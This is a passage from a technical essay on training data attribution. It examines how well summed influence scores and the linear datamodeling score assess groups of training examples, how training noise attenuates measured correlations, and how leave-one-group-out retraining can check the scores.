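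Predefined groups such as websites avoid the selection problem, but their summed scores can still be wrong for the same reasons.

### Neural networks and language models

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested summed scores on groups of very similar examples. They used six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, an image network. In five combinations, each group contained a random training example and the 399 examples whose model outputs were most similar to its own. The sixth used the small concrete dataset, with groups of 100. Within each combination, all 50 groups were the same size, so differences in size could not inflate the correlation as they might have in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

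The query was the average loss on held-out data. The rank correlation between summed influence-function scores and the retrained values was strong on MNIST but close to zero on the harder combinations. Summed scores from TRAK and TracIn did about as well. With 50 groups, a rank correlation near zero is uncertain by almost 0.3 in either direction, and training noise in the retrained values may have lowered the correlations. Noise can't fully explain the low correlations, though, because a corrected score compared with the same retrained values raised the correlation in all six combinations, by up to 0.67.

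The corrected score adds a term for the curvature of the query:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top} H_f\, d,$$

where $d$ is the predicted movement of the parameters and $H_f$ is the Hessian of the query. This term also splits into pairs of members, and similar examples with the same label usually contribute positively. Unlike the correction by Basu and colleagues, it leaves the predicted movement unchanged. It therefore can't repair the duplicate example for every query. The log-odds in logistic regression are linear in the parameters, so there the term is exactly zero. When Heo and colleagues tried the older correction on their six combinations, it gave unstable results.

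The choice of query may explain why the new term helped so much. Influence functions use the slope of the query at the trained parameters. Hu and colleagues point out that this slope is zero for the training loss, so every example gets a score of zero. The average held-out loss resembles the training loss, so its slope may poorly predict the effect of removing many examples.

These correlations are weak compared with the 0.96 that *Datamodels* reported for removals from CIFAR-10. Part of the difference is that those removals varied widely in size. Datamodels may also do better because they average an example's effect over random subsets of the data. If a network needs only one of two copies, each copy matters in the half of the subsets that lack the other, so each copy's score is half the effect and the two scores add up to the full effect. The sum is less accurate for larger clusters. With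 five interchangeable copies and subsets of half the data, each copy's score is a sixteenth of the effect, and the sum is only 31% of it.

Heo and colleagues also used the scores to select fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they chose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples and fine-tuned the model separately on each selection. Here the scores predict the effect of adding examples, so redundancy causes the opposite error, and the sum overestimates how much a set of similar examples will help.

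| Selection method | Average over seven tasks | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest influence scores | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 41.8 |
| Influence with the interaction term | 66.9 | 52.7 |

The second and fourth methods used the same gradients, so the difference of 9.5 points comes from how they combined the scores. Selecting the highest-scoring examples was worse than selecting at random. The figures are means over five seeds. On GSM8K, the shortfall from random selection was about ten times the standard deviation of the random results, while the gain from the interaction term was only about twice that. The experiment gives only indirect evidence about group scores, since a method could select good data without accurately predicting the effect of a given website.

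*Under the Influence* (2026) applied influence functions to small language models with the GPT-2 architecture. Interactions between training examples played a considerable role even in the chosen behaviours, which plausibly depend on specific examples. The study used only one seed, so the size of that role is uncertain.

### Which errors change the ranking

Scaling every group's summed score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of groups. If every summed score is half the true effect, the scores predict only half the fall in log-odds but still rank the websites correctly. The ranking can change when the factor differs between groups. The table shows three websites of equal size, with each group's true effect calculated from its summed score and its share of the curvature.

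| Website | Summed score | True effect if each supplies 50% of the curvature | True effect if they supply 10%, 20% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

With unequal shares, website C moves from last place to first. Averaging over more models would only make the wrong order more stable.

An error that is the same for every score is harmless only if the groups are the same size. If every score is too low by 0.001, the sum for a website with 1,000 photographs is too low by 1.0, while the sum for a website with 20 is too low by 0.02. Ranking groups by their mean score removes this problem, but it doesn't help when some groups contain more redundant examples than others.

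Redundancy causes this error only when the copies are in the same group. Suppose that website A contains 50 pairs of near-copies, while website B contains 100 photographs whose near-copies are all on a third website. Removing any single photograph could have an equally small effect for both websites, so their summed scores could be equally low. The low score is right for B, because its near-copies remain when it is removed, but wrong for A, because removing it takes away both members of every pair. Before trusting a ranking, a team can therefore count the near-copies within each group and test the low-scoring groups that contain many of them first, by retraining without them.

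## The linear datamodeling score for examples and for groups

Retraining a model without the data from one website checks the score for that group only. To check all of a method's scores at once, researchers use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well the scores predict the results of training on random subsets of the data.

### The procedure

For one test photograph of a frog and 50,000 training photographs, computing the LDS takes four steps:

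1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training set, all of the same size. Most papers use half the data, which here means 25,000 photographs.
2. Train $R$ networks with different seeds on each subset, and average the frog's log-odds over them.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the photographs in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the averaged log-odds over the $M$ subsets.

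Researchers then repeat steps 3 and 4 for many queries and report the average correlation. The $M \times R$ trainings take nearly all the compute, but researchers can reuse the trained networks for every query and attribution method.

Papers differ widely in how many subsets and seeds they use. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 64 subsets with three seeds each, for a total of 192 trained models. *Daunce* (2025) used 2,000 subsets and 10,000 queries. For CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 networks, using 300 subsets with 40 seeds each.

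### Why the sum does not average out the noise

The LDS depends only on how predictions differ between subsets. Each prediction is the sum of 25,000 scores, and summing makes the error small compared with the total. But in the differences between totals, the true effects accumulate no faster than the errors, so summing doesn't give the LDS the benefit of grouping.

We can show this exactly if effects add up, so that $F(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S}\delta_i$ for some constant $c$. Let $z_i$ be 1 if photograph $i$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise. When every subset contains a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ photographs, each $z_i$ has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Any two of them have covariance $-\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n-1)$, because a place that one photograph takes is not open to another. The covariance between the true values and the predictions is then

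$$\mathrm{Cov}_S\Big(\sum_i \delta_i z_i,\ \sum_i \hat\tau_i z_i\Big) = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,n}{n-1}\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)(\hat\tau_i-\bar\tau),$$

where $\bar\delta$ and $\bar\tau$ are averages over all the photographs. The two variances have the same form, so the factor in front cancels when we divide:

$$\mathrm{Corr}_S\Big(F(S),\ \sum_{i\in S}\hat\tau_i\Big) = \mathrm{Corr}_i(\delta_i, \hat\tau_i).$$

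The left side is the LDS, computed with Pearson instead of Spearman correlation and without training noise. The right side is the correlation between true effects and scores across single photographs. The size of the subsets cancels out.

Suppose that the true effects and the estimator noise both have a variance of 1. The correlation is then $\sqrt{1/2} = 0.71$. Across random halves of the 50,000 photographs, the sum of the true effects has a standard deviation of about 112, and so does the sum of the errors. (Rank stability for the same scores would be 0.50, the square of 0.71, because it compares two noisy lists instead of comparing one noisy list with the truth.)

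The subsets are all the same size, so adding a constant to every score shifts every prediction by the same amount. The LDS therefore can't detect a constant error shared by all the scores. It also can't detect whether the scores have the wrong scale.

Switching from Pearson to Spearman correlation makes little difference. If the predictions and true values follow a joint normal distribution, the Spearman correlation is $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, so a Pearson correlation of 0.71 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.69. Vary and colleagues compared the two correlations in 220 settings and, after allowing for the finite number of subsets, found average departures from this relation below 0.006.

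### Drawing whole groups

If the photographs come from websites with $m$ photographs each, and every subset is built from half of the websites instead of half of the photographs, the derivation still holds with websites in place of photographs. The LDS is then the correlation, across websites, between the true effects $\Delta_G$ and the summed scores.

In the variance split from the discussion of rank stability, 0.1 of the signal variance is shared within websites and 0.9 belongs to single photographs. If the estimator noise is independent with variance 1, the average over a website's 100 photographs has a signal variance of $0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109$ and a noise variance of 0.01, so the LDS is $\sqrt{0.109/0.119} = 0.96$. For random groups of 100, the signal and noise variances are both 0.01, and the LDS stays at 0.71.

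The scores are the same whether the subsets consist of photographs or of websites, but the prediction made from them changes. We can see this by replacing every photograph's score with the average score of its website.

| Score given to each photograph | LDS, subsets of photographs | LDS, subsets of websites |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Its website's average score | 0.32 | 0.96 |

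Averaging removes most of the noise, but it also removes the differences between photographs from the same website, which make up 90% of the signal. The averaged scores are excellent for comparing websites and poor for comparing photographs, so someone who tested them only with the usual random subsets would wrongly reject them.

A high LDS for photographs can also mislead, because the scores for whole websites may still be wrong. A random half of the photographs usually contains 40 to 60 of each website's 100, and almost never leaves out a whole website. If a website consists largely of near-copies, its summed score may badly understate the effect of removing it, and the usual LDS would hardly show the problem. Subsets made up of whole websites test for this problem because each one leaves out half of the websites completely.

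When effects are not additive, no set of scores can reach an LDS of 1. If the best additive prediction explains a fraction $A$ of the variance of $F(S)$ across subsets, the Pearson form of the LDS cannot exceed $\sqrt{A}$. With $A = 0.8$, the limit is 0.89.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give an extreme example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds only if it trains on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the predicted value for every pair of groups is 1/2. Yet four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The Shapley values are exact, but their LDS over pairs is undefined because the LDS is a correlation and the predictions are constant.

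### How training noise lowers the score

The derivation compared the predictions with the expected values $F(S)$. Real evaluations use an average over $R$ seeds, which contains training noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. If the attribution method and the retraining use independent seeds, this noise does not change the covariance between predictions and retrained values, but it does increase the variance of the retrained values. Vary and colleagues show that the measured Pearson correlation is therefore

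$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation without training noise, and $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of $F(S)$ across subsets. The noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ is the variation between seeds divided by the variation caused by the choice of subset. Drawing more subsets gives a more precise estimate of the attenuated correlation but does not remove the attenuation.

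Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the language model BERT on QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question), and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the median over queries and the factor that follows from it.

| Task | Median $\lambda$ | Factor, 1 seed | Factor, 5 seeds | Factor, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
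| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On a typical CIFAR-10 query, a perfect attribution method would have a measured correlation of only 0.48 if each subset were trained with one seed, and 0.77 with five. The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, while BERT and GPT-2 started from fixed pretrained weights, which probably explains much of the difference in $\lambda$. For WikiText-2, the researchers also used the same seeds for every subset, so any part of a seed's effect that was the same for all subsets cancelled out.

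These ratios also give a rough estimate of how small single effects are. If effects are additive, $\sigma_F^2$ is about $n\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times the variance of the single effects $\delta_i$. For CIFAR-10 that multiple is 12,500, so the variance between seeds is $3.43 \times 12{,}500$, or about 43,000, times the variance of $\delta_i$, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 207 times the standard deviation of $\delta_i$. By the earlier formula, detecting an effect as large as the standard deviation of $\delta_i$ would take about 343,000 runs with the photograph and as many without it.

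The earlier illustration assumed a ratio of 100 and needed 80,000 runs on each side, so if anything it understated the number of runs needed for a single example. The corresponding numbers are about 19,000 for QNLI and 3,600 for WikiText-2, which has only 4,656 training passages. All three numbers are for models trained on half the data. They were also calculated as if all of $\sigma_F^2$ were additive. Any interactions would make the effects of single examples even smaller, though a few memorised examples or near-copies could have effects far above the standard deviation.

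The idea about averaging is therefore wrong for estimator noise but partly right for training noise. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 differ in thousands of photographs, whose combined effect is comparable to the variation between seeds, whereas a leave-one-out test removes only one photograph. With a single retraining per photograph, the same CIFAR-10 figures give an attenuation factor of about 0.005 for the correlation between scores and leave-one-out results, compared with 0.48 for the LDS.

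This may explain a benchmark result. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine attribution methods by both measures. On neural networks, all nine were close to random in their correlation with leave-one-out retraining, but six did better than random on the LDS. On logistic regression, where training has a single best solution and seeds should hardly matter, all nine beat random on both measures. Training noise would produce this pattern more easily than bad attribution scores alone would.

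### Getting the same score from fewer trainings

Training more seeds per subset reduces the attenuation. But with a fixed total of $N = MR$ trainings, it also leaves fewer subsets, which makes the correlation less precise. Vary and colleagues derive a bound on the typical error of plain averaging, with one part proportional to $\sqrt{R/N}$, from the small number of subsets, and another proportional to $\lambda/R$, from the attenuation. When $R$ is chosen to minimize the bound, the bound falls as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many trainings.

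Their correction estimates the training noise and subtracts it. It needs at least two seeds per subset:

1. Compute the variance between seeds within each subset, and average these variances over the subsets to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
2. Subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from the variance of the averaged outputs across subsets, which leaves an estimate of $\sigma_F^2$.
3. Compute the correlation with this smaller variance in the denominator.

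With two seeds and $\lambda = 3.43$, the uncorrected value is 61% of the true one, so the correction would raise a measured correlation of 0.30 to 0.49. The bound on the corrected score's error falls as $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many trainings instead of eight. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained even after averaging 20 seeds.

To avoid dividing by a variance near zero, Vary and colleagues never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed one. With two seeds per subset, the correction therefore removes only part of the attenuation for the noisiest queries, those with $\lambda$ above 6.

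To compare a new method with published scores that include the attenuation from five seeds, one can estimate $\rho$ and $\lambda$ from two seeds and set $R = 5$ in the formula. Across the three tasks, this reproduced the five-seed score as accurately as training all five seeds did, with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs.

A separate correction deals with the number of subsets, since a Spearman correlation has the same bias over few subsets as over few groups. The corrected value is

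$$\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho - 3\hat\kappa}{M-2},$$

where $\hat\rho$ and $\hat\kappa$ are the Spearman and Kendall correlations over the $M$ subsets. For TRAK scores on CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it, when judged against the score from all 300. Even four subsets gave a typical error of only 3.2%.

Using four subsets still required 160 trainings, because each subset's output was an average over 40 seeds. The small error also depends on averaging over 2,000 queries. In a study with only one query, such as a model's overall accuracy, the random error would probably be much larger than the bias.

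Vary and colleagues also forecast how much an ensemble would improve a method's LDS. Averaging the scores of $E$ models divides the estimator noise by $E$, so the LDS follows the same kind of formula, with a ratio $c$ of estimator noise to signal in place of $\lambda$. From an ensemble of $K$ models, the forecast for $E$ models is

$$\rho_E \approx \rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

If effects add up, two training runs are enough to estimate $c$ roughly. When the scores from the two runs correlate at $r$, the ratio is $c = (1-r)/r$. A correlation of 0.50 gives $c = 1$. Going from two models to ten would then raise the LDS by 17%, and even the largest ensemble could raise it by no more than 22% over two models, because adding models doesn't remove systematic error.

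The forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured values on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five models because its single-model scores varied more. A team can therefore use such forecasts to decide whether to train ten more models.

### How drawing groups lowers the noise-to-signal ratio

Vary and colleagues always drew subsets by example, but their formula for the attenuation applies equally to subsets of whole websites. As before, the training noise $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ stays about the same and the signal changes. With $B$ and $W$ again the shared and individual variances, now of the true effects,

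$$\sigma_F^2 \approx n\alpha(1-\alpha)(B+W) \quad\text{for subsets of photographs},$$

$$\sigma_F^2 \approx n\alpha(1-\alpha)(mB+W) \quad\text{for subsets of websites}.$$

Let $\beta = B/(B+W)$ be the shared fraction of the signal. Drawing websites divides $\lambda$ by $1+(m-1)\beta$. This divisor reaches its maximum, $m$, when all the photographs on a website have the same effect. With random groups, $\beta$ is about zero and $\lambda$ does not change.

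With $m = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43 would fall to 0.31. The table combines this with the estimator noise from the earlier example.

| Subsets drawn from | LDS without training noise | Measured, 1 seed | Measured, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single photographs | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Random groups of 100 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Websites, independent estimator noise | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
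| Websites, a tenth of the estimator noise shared | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the errors shared by photographs on the same website cancel all the benefit of grouping, so the scores are no more accurate for websites than for photographs. But the measured LDS with one seed still rises from 0.34 to 0.62, because the retrained values are less noisy. A paper that reported these two numbers would appear to show that group scores are nearly twice as good.

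$\lambda$ falls only if the websites differ from each other. If every website consisted of equally helpful photographs, all the groups would be perfectly aligned, but exchanging one website for another would change nothing, so subsets of fixed size would provide no signal to measure. Similarly, $\lambda$ would go up if helpful and harmful photographs balanced within each group.

### What a fair comparison needs

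Testing whether grouping makes scores more accurate requires comparing the LDS for groups with the LDS for examples, using the same trained models, query, attribution scores, and fraction of the data in each subset. Both values need the correction for training noise, because using equal numbers of seeds would not make the attenuation equal.

These details can substantially change published scores. For EK-FAC on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, Quirke and colleagues report an LDS of 0.257, while Vary and colleagues report 0.464. Quirke and colleagues trained with a batch size of 64 instead of 8, and apparently used scores from one model, while Vary and colleagues averaged scores from ten. Quirke and colleagues also report 0.983 for MAGIC, although with a single independent seed even a perfect method would reach only about 0.85 at the median $\lambda$ for WikiText-2. They presumably retrained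 with the original seed, which suits a method that targets one fixed run.

The groups should be the same size, because differences in size can inflate the LDS and other correlations between summed scores and retraining results. If group sizes differed and more data improved the query's value, even a method that gave every photograph the same positive score would get a positive LDS.

The LDS for groups is also noisier when there are fewer groups, because it is a correlation across $k$ groups. Scores unrelated to the true effects will still produce values with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{k-1}$ around zero, which is 0.23 for 20 groups and 0.004 for 50,000 photographs. Training on more subsets does not reduce this spread. The usual confidence intervals, such as those in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, do not include it because they come from resampling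 the subsets.

Random groups of the same size and number are a good control for this test, as they are for rank stability. Unlike the rank-stability test, this one requires training new models, because each training subset in existing collections of retrained models includes about half of every website.

### Published scores for groups

The fullest set of LDS results for groups comes from Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*. They wanted to divide credit for an image generator among the people who supplied or labelled its training images, and used three datasets:

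- 10,000 small photographs in 20 classes, each class with its own labeller. The query was the Inception Score, a measure of how distinct and varied the generated images are.
- 895 portraits of 50 celebrities. The query was the demographic diversity of the generated faces.
- 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings by 258 artists. The query was the 90th percentile of a predicted aesthetic score over 50 generated images.

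For each dataset, the researchers retrained the model on data from random halves of the contributors, using 100 subsets per evaluation. They computed group scores by summing the TRAK scores of each contributor's images, and did the same with D-TRAK, a variant for diffusion models. They also retrained the model without each contributor in turn, and estimated Shapley values by fitting an additive model to the results of many contributor subsets. To save time, they obtained those subset results by pruning the original model and briefly fine-tuning it on each subset. The last row of the table gives the standard deviation calculated from $1/\sqrt{k-1}$.

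| Group score | 20 labellers | 50 celebrities | 258 artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed TRAK | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Summed D-TRAK | 0.11 | −0.27 | 0.11 |
| Leave-one-contributor-out | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Shapley value | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Standard deviation for meaningless scores | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

All the summed scores are within two standard deviations of zero, so they are hard to tell from scores assigned at random. Lin and colleagues conclude that adding up scores for single images is not enough to credit contributors for such properties. That seems right for the scores they used, but the result does not show that grouping caused the poor performance. TRAK and D-TRAK estimated effects on a loss for particular generated images, and the researchers then averaged these estimates. The properties they wanted to attribute were those of the whole collection of generated images,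 so the scores might have done just as badly for single training images.

The Shapley values clearly did better for the labellers and artists. They had an advantage because the method fits an additive model to the results of training on contributor subsets, and the LDS tests additive predictions of such results. The figure for the artists is also uncertain, since an appendix table lists 0.61 for fine-tuning without pruning and 0.52 for the pruned version.

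Training noise may have lowered all of these values. For the celebrities, Shapley values from full retraining on 500 subsets reached only 0.29, which could mean that $\lambda$ was high, that the effects were not additive, or that 500 subsets were too few. Lin and colleagues do not report $\lambda$, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Heidari and colleagues computed the LDS for far fewer groups. They trained transformers on combinations of 8 or 12 groups of data. Each question in the task chains several relations together, and some groups supply the same relation. They then fitted eight kinds of datamodel to the results, seven of which allowed for interactions between groups. For each datamodel, they compared its direct predictions for new combinations with the predictions from summing its Shapley values.

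With eight groups, the summed values had an LDS between 0.28 and 0.40, while the direct predictions of the seven models with interactions had correlations between 0.57 and 0.76 with the same retrained outcomes. Those models had captured a good deal of how the groups worked together, and summing lost much of that information. With 12 groups, the LDS was below 0.04 for every model, but summing was not the main problem, because the direct predictions were almost as poor, with a best correlation of 0.16.

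Neither study reports an LDS for single examples next to the one for groups. The LDS for single images in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, which introduced D-TRAK, can't serve as the comparison because it uses different subsets and queries. No published study seems to have compared the two under matched conditions, with the same scores and a correction for training noise. The rise from 0.71 to 0.96 was calculated from assumed variances, and nobody appears to have measured how much of it occurs with real groups.

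## Retraining without whole groups as a check

Even if grouping doesn't make scores more accurate, it might make them easier to check. The argument for trusting group scores on that ground runs like this:

1. Checking group scores takes fewer retrainings than checking scores for single examples.
2. Retraining measures a group's effect more precisely than a single example's effect.
3. Scores that people can check against retraining deserve more trust.
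4. Group scores therefore deserve more trust.

Each premise is partly true, but they mostly support trusting the effects measured by retraining. Whether a team should also trust the scores depends on how it uses them.

### Retraining budgets

Leaving out each of $K$ units in turn takes $(K+1)R$ trainings, with $R$ seeds on the full data and $R$ seeds without each unit. The last column of the table assumes two minutes per training.

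| Units left out in turn | Trainings, 1 seed | Trainings, 10 seeds | Time, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 photographs | 50,001 | 500,010 | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 random photographs | 1,001 | 10,010 | 14 days |
| 20 random photographs | 21 | 210 | 7 hours |
| All 20 websites | 21 | 210 | 7 hours |

The advantage of leaving out websites instead of single photographs is mostly that websites have larger effects, which belongs to the premise about precision. Testing every website instead of every photograph does cut the number of retraining runs by a factor of about 2,400, but a random sample is enough to judge an attribution method, and 20 photographs take as many runs as 20 websites. The photographs' effects are too small to measure, so we would learn almost nothing from a sample of 20.

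The LDS also takes far fewer than 50,001 trainings. The benchmark described in *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, a documentation page for the quanda software library, trains 100 subset models by default, and Quirke and colleagues trained 400. These numbers are similar to the 210 trainings for websites. Unlike the LDS, leave-one-group-out retraining measures the effect of each named website.

Training a language model even a few dozen times can take too much compute. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, using about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about 780 per model on average. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

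### How precisely retraining measures a website

Training with ten seeds with the data and ten without it can detect effects of about $0.9\sigma$ or more, whether the removed data is one photograph or a whole website. Removing a group therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio only if the group's effect is larger than a single example's.

If the 20 websites are equally large, each supplies 2,500 photographs. In the running example ($\delta = 0.001$, $\sigma = 0.1$), a website with 55% helpful photographs has an effect of 0.25, which two runs on each side are enough to detect. With random signs, the typical effect is 0.05, which takes 32 runs on each side. Both are far fewer than the 80,000 runs needed on each side for one photograph, so this premise holds for most large groups, but not for a group whose members' effects cancel.

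Some of the measured effect may come from making the training set 5% smaller rather than from the website's content, because removing any other 2,500 photographs might lower the log-odds too. Retraining without a random 2,500 photographs would show how much of the effect comes from size. Replacing the website's photographs with others would keep the size fixed, but it would measure the effect of replacement rather than removal. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing data, reweighting it and replacing the mixture are separate interventions, and that an estimate for one does not apply to another. A score can therefore predict the effect of removal correctly and still differ from the result of a replacement experiment.

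### Leaving out one website or several at once

Leave-one-group-out retraining uses its runs inefficiently, because a run without website A says nothing about website B. The alternative is to train on random combinations of websites and fit a regression with one coefficient per website, as *Datamodels* did for single images. If each combination includes each website with probability one half, about half of the $N$ runs contain website A and half do not. The difference between the two averages has a variance of

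$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N},$$

once the regression has accounted for the other websites. The same runs provide an equally precise estimate for every other website. Leaving out one website at a time gives a variance of $2(K+1)\sigma^2/N$, which grows with the number of websites. More generally, if each website is absent with probability $q$, the variance for the regression is about $\sigma^2/(Nq(1-q))$ when $N$ is much larger than $K$.

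| Design for 20 websites and 210 trainings | Standard error of each effect |
|---|---|
| One website out at a time, 10 seeds each | $0.45\sigma$ |
| One out at a time, with about 38 runs on the full data | $0.38\sigma$ |
| Random combinations, each website absent 10% of the time | $0.23\sigma$ |
| Random combinations, each website absent half the time | $0.14\sigma$ |

The second row improves on the first because it has more full-data runs, which every comparison reuses. A team would need about 2,200 training runs to match the last row by leaving out one website at a time.

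However, the regression estimates a different quantity from leave-one-group-out retraining. Suppose two websites hold near-copies of the same photographs, and removing both would lower the log-odds by 0.5 while removing either alone would change nothing. Leave-one-group-out retraining gives each website an effect of zero. The regression, with each website absent half the time, gives each an effect of 0.25, because each matters only when the other is missing. Such interactions also add scatter around the fitted line, so the standard errors in the last two rows are somewhat too small.

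Zero is the right answer for deciding whether to drop one website and keep the rest. If each website were absent 10% of the time, the regression would give 0.05, close to zero, with a standard error still half that of the usual design. That seems a good compromise for a team that wants to approximate $\Delta_G$ on a limited budget. Random halves are more informative for choosing among many possible mixtures, and the same trained models can supply the subsets for a group LDS.

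### A thousand leave-one-out models

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the inverse Hessian with statistics from parameters sampled near the trained network. Hoogland announced the method in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and reported that it was competitive on the LDS. A commenter asked why the field doesn't replace the LDS with a better benchmark by training about 1,000 models, each without a single example rather than a group. The commenter argued that the LDS is noisy, so a thousand exact measurements should be better than a million approximate ones.

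A heavily optimised training run of a 124-million-parameter GPT model on 730 million tokens took a little over two minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The commenter also estimated that a thousand such runs would take about 38 hours and cost around $1,000.

The comments around the proposal don't address the question, but the noise-to-signal ratios for the LDS suggest an answer. The variance between seeds is about 450 times the variance of single effects on WikiText-2, compared with 43,000 times on CIFAR-10, as calculated earlier. The table shows the correlation a perfect attribution method would get for one query with 1,000 trainings, using one seed each.

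| Task | 1,000 leave-one-out models | LDS with 1,000 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 0.047 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.48 |

A correlation over 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.03 from chance alone. On WikiText-2, a perfect method would barely stand out from a useless one, and on CIFAR-10 it wouldn't stand out at all. Raising the perfect method's expected score to two standard deviations on CIFAR-10 would take about 170 seeds per example, or 170,000 trainings. Averaging over many queries would help, but less than if the queries were independent, because they all use the same trained models. In the proposed GPT run, a 1,000-token document would make up less than 1/700,000 of the training text, so its effect would probably be even harder to detect than a WikiText-2 passage's.

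If the target is the average over seeds, leave-one-out retraining is much noisier than the LDS. The proposal makes more sense for one particular training run, because with the original seed and repeatable hardware, the 1,000 measurements are exact. This would be a good benchmark for methods such as MAGIC and would test removal from the full training set, which the LDS does not.

Low agreement with leave-one-out retraining can have causes other than training noise. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues split the discrepancy between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining in neural networks into five terms.

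A thousand training runs allow many more repeats per condition when removing groups than when removing single examples. For 20 websites, they would allow 47 seeds in each condition, enough to detect any effect above about $0.4\sigma$.

### Checkable scores and checked scores

Retraining without a group makes the group's score more believable only if someone does the retraining and the result supports the score. The summed scores that Lin and colleagues gave to image contributors could be checked this way, and they turned out to be hard to tell from random numbers. The mechanism scores in the tabular model could also be checked, but the published removals did not test them.

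There is more reason to trust a method's scores once it has passed a demanding check on similar groups. Such a check is difficult with only 20 websites, because the correlation between the scores and the effects measured by retraining must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Publishing only the successful checks would weaken the evidence further.

If retraining is feasible, other researchers can also find mistakes, and developers of attribution methods can learn which changes improve their methods. This should produce better group scores over time, but it gives no reason to believe a particular score today.

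### When retraining makes the scores unnecessary

A team that has retrained without each of the 20 websites in turn already knows their effects, to within the standard error. Attribution scores that agree with those results add almost nothing, and if the scores clearly disagree, the team should believe the retraining. The team therefore doesn't need the attribution method for the groups it used to check the method.

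The check is useful only if the team then relies on the scores for groups it has not tested by retraining. Suppose there are 200 websites, and the team picks 20 at random and retrains without each one in turn. If the scores correlate with the measured effects at 0.8, the 95% interval for the correlation across such websites is roughly 0.55 to 0.92. That would be a fair reason to use the scores for the other 180. The measured effects would also show whether the scores tend to be too small, and by about what factor.

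The random choice matters because, if the team retrained only without the highest- and lowest-scoring websites, the correlation would look better than it is for those in between, where many decisions are harder. Extending the scores to websites from next year's crawl also requires assuming that the new websites resemble the old ones in how much they overlap and how strongly they affect the model.

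Checking attribution scores on some queries and then using them on others is less often worthwhile, because a team that keeps its 210 trained models can measure the groups' effects on a new query by running it on each model, without more training. Attribution saves effort only if the team has deleted the models or if the measurement itself takes a lot of work, as it would if human raters had to judge hundreds of answers from every model.

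A method that passes this check on one query may fail it on another. For example, it could predict effects on average test loss well but effects on a rare behaviour badly. The check should therefore use a random sample of the kind of queries the team plans to study later.

### Scores inside a checked group

A successful check on websites also gives very little evidence that the scores for the photographs within them are accurate. Adding random numbers that sum to zero within each website changes the photographs' scores but not the website totals. The new scores therefore pass the same check, even if the random numbers are large enough to make the ranking of photographs meaningless. The check compares 20 totals with 20 measured effects, which leaves 49,980 of the 50,000 scores free to take any value.

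Real methods don't add arbitrary numbers, so a method that computes every website's total from the gradients of its photographs, and gets the totals right, is probably doing something right for the photographs too. But a total can be accurate because errors cancel, or because the method detects a feature that all the photographs on a website share, even though it fails to distinguish between them.

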